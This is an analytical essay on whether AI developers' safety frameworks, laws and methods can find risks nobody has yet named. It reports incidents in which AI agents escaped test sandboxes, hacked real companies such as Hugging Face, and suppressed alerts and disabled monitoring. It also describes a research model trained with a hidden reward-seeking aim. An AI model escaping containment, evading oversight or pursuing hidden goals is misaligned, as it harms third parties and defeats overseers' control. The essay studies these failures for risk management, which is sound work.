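Three competitors disclosed similar incidents within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* mentions that Anthropic and Meta had admitted their models hacked real systems during tests, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems. Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

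All three companies could have learned from OpenAI's 2024 report on o1, which described a model exploiting a mistake in the setup of its own test. The obvious lesson was to have someone try to break out of a test environment before putting a capable model inside it. The announcement of 21 July made that lesson urgent. It came too late for tests that had already gone wrong, but a laboratory that ran hacking tests afterwards without checking that they were isolated would have almost no excuse.

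Knowledge was scattered among the companies, as it was among OpenAI's teams. If one company had noticed and published such an incident in the spring, the people who handled OpenAI's alarm in June might have read it differently. Newsday, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI published a new warning in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. After that warning, no laboratory can treat the absence of alarms as proof that its agents are behaving properly.

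## AI safety frameworks: whether a search for unknown risks is enough

Every major AI laboratory now knows that its agents can leave a test and attack another company. Nobody knows what the next surprise will be, so a developer that wants to be ready has to look for dangers it cannot yet name. Any promise to do this should be in the developer's frontier safety framework, a document in which it explains how it will identify and handle catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and many other companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write their own.

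### What twelve companies promise

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A framework got 0 per cent for any matter it did not mention. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

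One criterion was whether the company commits to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has identified. All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10 per cent. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 hint that red-teaming may find new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a search for unknown risks.

The companies did much better on their rules for deciding whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent. But such rules only help against dangers already on a company's list, and most lists have two to four entries. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves, partly because studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity". That is a poor reason to leave a risk out, since research on any new danger is immature at first.

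The scores measure whether companies have made written commitments, not how good those commitments are or what the companies do. In 2022 Anthropic described how it had invited people to attack its models in any way they liked, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for this because a research paper may describe a single experiment. By contrast, xAI promised to share the results of its safety tests and then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The benchmark comes from a proposal led by one of SaferAI's own researchers, and SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has rewritten its framework since.

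A score near zero is good evidence that outsiders could not hold a company to a search for unknown risks, though it is only weak evidence that the company does no such search.

### The workstream that disappeared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed "Seeking out unknown-unknowns" as one of its five elements. The company admitted that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and planned a dedicated workstream to find new categories. This work would include following research, monitoring how people misused its products, and continually reviewing whether to add to the list.

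The main text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the earlier version in April of that year, does not include a search for unknown risks. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it passes five tests, the first of which is that somebody can identify a path by which AI would lead to severe harm. Risks that fail one of the five may go on a second list for further research, and the company reviews both lists from time to time, but a risk that nobody has thought of cannot go on either. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the change as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

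Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI now plans to deal with unknown unknowns by revising the framework once they become known, which he said defeats the purpose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the same online community, called the new structure more sensible but the plans for guarding against misaligned models inadequate.

Mowshowitz is right in principle, but a workstream depends on the quality of its staff, and the shorter 2025 document was in some ways more perceptive. Its research list included models that deliberately do badly in safety tests and models that sabotage their safeguards. It also warned that a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. Fifteen months later, agents escaped from a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had identified the danger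 but misjudged how close it was. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Pachocki added, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." A company that takes this advice still needs to make someone responsible for following it. In 2023 OpenAI gave that responsibility to its Preparedness team. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

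The frameworks that companies revised in 2026 do little to fill the gap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company identifies and evaluates risks, but Anthropic's first risk report under the new version concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". This is a sensible way to report on known dangers, but it doesn't help with unknown ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, defends some of the revision, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. The same argument could apply to OpenAI's deletion if nobody was doing the work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework, to cover the training of models as well as their release.

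### What the law asks for

According to GovAI, company frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers therefore started from documents organised around named dangers.

The European Union has gone furthest beyond them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It must also draw on research, incidents and near misses to list other serious risks that the model might pose, then decide which qualify as systemic. Its testing must include open-ended work to reveal unexpected behaviour. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for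 a hypothetical developer based mainly on the Code, makes risk identification the first step of its risk assessment.

This comes close to a duty to search for the unimagined, but its force depends on how hard the Commission presses companies about the second list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both the Code and California's law, describes "structured processes" for identifying risks but lists only the Code's four categories. The framework is only the public summary of what OpenAI gives the EU, so the full version may say more.

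California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. This definition excludes harms that nobody could have foreseen, but it may include harms that a developer could have foreseen and did not. Californian courts could therefore have to decide what was foreseeable, as courts did in the disputes over ampoules and lamps.

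The law also gives developers an incentive not to promise a search for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A developer that never promised a search cannot violate its framework by failing to do one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian model. Legislators could remove the incentive by requiring every company to search and letting each choose its method.

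### Ways of searching

Requiring a search for unknown risks would make sense only if searching works. There is some evidence that the main methods work, but less than their popularity suggests.

Horizon scanning is an organised search for developments and dangers that few people have noticed yet. The conservation biologist William Sutherland and his colleagues have run one every year since 2009. Each participant consults colleagues and suggests issues. The group scores these for novelty and possible importance, discusses a shortlist, and scores it again. In 2019 Sutherland's group reviewed the fifteen issues from the first scan. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely important. Six had produced moderate effects, one had produced a small effect, and three had not emerged.

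That is a respectable record for a group that deliberately chose obscure subjects. But counting how many of the fifteen came true doesn't show whether the list missed important issues. Horizon scanning also collects questions that someone has already asked. It would have helped the biologists who planned mirror cells in 2019, because chemists had described the danger in 1992, but it would not have helped Midgley.

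A second method is meant to draw more ideas from the people already involved. Before carrying out a plan, they imagine that it has failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised this exercise, the premortem, in a 2007 article for the Harvard Business Review. He wrote that a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington had found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

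Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, telling some that the event was certain and others that it was only possible. Those told it was certain gave more reasons, and more concrete ones. Whether the event lay in the past or the future made little difference. The researchers did not check whether the reasons were correct, and nobody in the experiments was planning anything. A longer list might contain only more of the familiar reasons. Later work by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than simply listing its drawbacks did. That is a benefit, since the overconfident version of Nadia, who approved her seat covers without any doubt, was the hardest to reach by argument, but it is not evidence that she would have thought of the gas.

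Engineers have more systematic methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes several that could be adapted to AI. In a hazard and operability study, analysts apply a fixed set of words, such as "no", "more" and "less", to each feature of a design to identify possible deviations, then ask what could cause each one and what would follow. In failure mode and effects analysis, they break a system into parts and ask how each might fail.

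Suppose an analyst had applied the word "more" to each feature of OpenAI's hacking test. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another, so more contact would mean that they exchanged messages. They were supposed to have no open access to the internet, so more access would mean that they reached it. This method takes patience but hardly any imagination, which makes it attractive to an agency or company that wants to make imagination routine, as the 9/11 Commission urged. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the features. Contact between agents is an obvious choice now, but an analyst in 2025 might have examined computing costs and the security of the test questions instead.

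Ziosi and colleagues think that these methods work less well for the most capable AI systems, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do in the way an engineer can list the pipes in a chemical plant. They add that published catalogues of AI risks may seem more complete than they are. Databases of past AI incidents are also incomplete, because people report the events that attract attention, and events that have not happened yet are absent.

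In 2014, Henry Potts and colleagues compared two structured methods for finding risks at a clinic for patients taking drugs that prevent blood clots. On the same day, staff identified 72 risks using failure mode analysis and 61 using a guided form of "what if" brainstorming. Fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other. Neither list had much in common with the risks that accident investigations and staff interviews had already revealed. The participants found both sessions useful, and the results suggest that they were right, but also that one session is not enough.

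Red-teaming differs from these methods because testers can find a danger in the system itself without having thought of it beforehand. Much red-teaming targets a named danger, as when biologists test whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Open-ended red-teamers instead report anything that worries them. In an experiment Anthropic described in 2022, 324 people made nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful replies out of its models, and the results ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice.

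An experiment whose organisers know what there is to find can show how much testers miss, which a count of discoveries cannot. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim of doing whatever it believed the programs that scored its answers would reward, even when users would not want it. Four teams that had not been told about the aim then looked for anything wrong with the model. Three found the aim. Those three could examine the model's internal activity and training data as well as talk to it, while the fourth could only talk to it.

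The researchers who planted the problem had already thought of it, and teams told to find something wrong search harder than people who expect to find nothing. Even so, the result suggests that an open-ended search can succeed, and that its success depends heavily on access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. If the assessors are allowed to report whatever they notice, their work could do more to find unknown risks than the deleted workstream.

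### Estimating what a search has missed

Comparing two searches can also indicate how much both missed. To estimate how many fish live in a pond, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the pond's fish they caught the first time. Since the early 1990s, software engineers have used the same reasoning to estimate how many faults their reviewers have overlooked.

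Suppose that two teams work independently on the same AI system. One lists 20 risks and the other 15, and 10 risks are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 risks, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all risks, its 20 are two-thirds of the total, which gives

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams named 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different risks, so about five are still missing. The result depends strongly on the overlap:

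| Risks on both lists | Estimated total | Different risks found | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 50 | 29 | 21 |

Numbers this small leave a wide margin of error. In the middle case, the total could plausibly be anything from 25 to about 36.

The same arithmetic applies to the clinic. Fewer than half of the 61 risks were shared, so there were at most 30 shared risks and the estimated total is at least 146. With 30 shared risks, the staff had found 72 + 61 − 30 = 103 different ones and missed an estimated 43. With fewer shared risks, the estimate of what they missed is higher. This is only a rough guide, because the two sessions took place on the same day with the same people, and each method drew attention to different parts of the clinic's work.

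The estimate assumes that every risk is equally easy to find, and that assumption fails for the dangers that matter here. Suppose that 8 of the 10 shared risks were so obvious that no competent team could miss them. Finding those 8 is no evidence that either team was thorough. Of the less obvious risks, one team found 12 and the other found 7, with only 2 in common. The less obvious risks then number about 12 × 7 / 2 = 42, and adding the 8 obvious ones gives a total of about 50. The teams have therefore missed about 25 risks instead of the 5 first estimated, although their lists are the same.

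In the extreme case, a risk that neither team could conceive of has no effect on the estimate, just as fish small enough to slip through both nets have no effect on either catch. If ten risks require a concept from a field in which neither team has any training, the lists still contain 20 and 15 entries with 10 in common, and the estimate is still 30, as it would be if there were a thousand such risks. The estimate can therefore show that a list is missing many risks, but not that it is complete.

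When two teams search for unknown risks, the second should have different training from the first, even if its list is shorter. The people who identified the risk of nuclear winter knew about forest fires and Martian dust, and a third team of weapons designers would probably have overlooked it as the others had. The need for different training also limits how far a developer can rely on AI systems to do the searching. OpenAI is already using its own models to attack its security boundaries, which is a cheap way to try many ideas. But two models that learned from much the same text are likely to miss the same things, and a large overlap between their lists would make the search look more thorough than it was.

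### When the search finds nothing

In March 2006 six healthy men in London received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that its makers hoped would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Monkeys had tolerated doses 500 times as large. The doctors injected the men about ten minutes apart. Within an hour and a half all six were seriously ill, and their organs soon began to fail. They survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. The British regulator attributed the reaction to an unpredicted biological action of the drug in humans.

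Some experts thought the company should have chosen a lower dose. If it did search for dangers as well as anyone could ask, it would be wrong to blame it for not knowing what the drug would do. But five of the six men would have been unharmed if the doctors had injected one and waited until the next day. The doctors did not need to imagine the reaction to see the point of waiting, because first trials in humans are done to find out what animal tests do not reveal. An expert group appointed by the government later recommended this precaution.

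This seems to me a good reason to think that a diligent search does not fulfill the whole duty. People who have searched diligently can answer the charge that they didn't think of the danger. But going ahead at full speed is a separate decision, and people who make it know that their search may have missed something.

The opposing argument is that a duty nobody can finish is unfair. On this view, people who have searched as well as they reasonably can have nothing left to do, and if they must go on guarding against dangers they cannot describe, they will either do nothing useful or never act at all. Graham inspected every ampoule, and the judges rightly did not require him to guard against everything else that might have been wrong with them.

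How much a fruitless search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to succeed. If p is the chance, before the search, that a product contains a serious hidden danger, and d is the chance that the search would find such a danger, then after a search that finds nothing the chance is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose a product has a 20 per cent chance of carrying an unknown danger, and a search finds nothing. If the product is of a familiar kind and the search would find nine dangers in ten, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If the product is new and the search would find only three in ten, the chance falls only to about 15 per cent, which is not very reassuring. Nobody knows the true figures for an advanced AI system, but the lack of a safety record and the trouble that established methods have with such systems both suggest that a search would have a low chance of finding a danger.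 An anaesthetist giving a familiar injection has more reason to trust his checks than a developer testing a model unlike any before it.

The remaining duty grows with the novelty of the technology and the harm it might do, and shrinks as experience accumulates. It need not halt work, because some precautions protect against dangers that nobody has described. One is going slowly, provided people learn something while they wait. Delay doesn't help if the danger continues in the meantime, as it did when TEPCO ran its reactors without new protection for nearly three years while waiting for a study.

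Monitoring can also reveal unexpected risks, but only if it covers more than the known dangers and somebody is prepared to believe a strange result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system that looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. It would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it would have missed a model that flattered its users. The British Antarctic Survey, by contrast, had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s with no reason to expect a hole, so when one appeared it had the record to prove it. NASA's satellite had picked up the same low readings, but its software flagged them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when Farman's team at the Survey published.

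The third precaution is to keep steps reversible. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that people who expect to learn more later should be willing to give something up to avoid a step they cannot undo. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, cannot withdraw them because anyone may have a copy. Other things being equal, it should search and wait longer before publishing weights than before offering the same model through its own website.

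These measures delay training and require more computing. OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and that in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored activities. This burden is substantial, but a leading company can plainly bear it.

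The objection developers take most seriously is that a careful company that slows down may only let a careless one take the lead. For this reason, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the risk and stays more protective than the rival. This makes some sense for a known danger, because people can already get from the rival's model whatever OpenAI would be withholding.

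This reasoning fails for a danger that nobody has identified, because OpenAI could not know whether the rival's model had the same hidden flaw, and so could not claim that its own release would add no risk. Competition may still be a reason not to pause for long. It is a much weaker excuse for skipping measures that take little time, such as letting outsiders trained in other fields examine a model, keeping full records of what it does, and giving someone the authority to stop it.

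A developer also has to act on the risks it finds. Ten of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10 per cent or less for explaining how the discovery of a new risk would change the rest of their safety work. Unless a developer has decided beforehand who must be told of a new danger and who can halt the work, it can delay reporting the danger or acting on it, as TEPCO did with its tsunami estimate.
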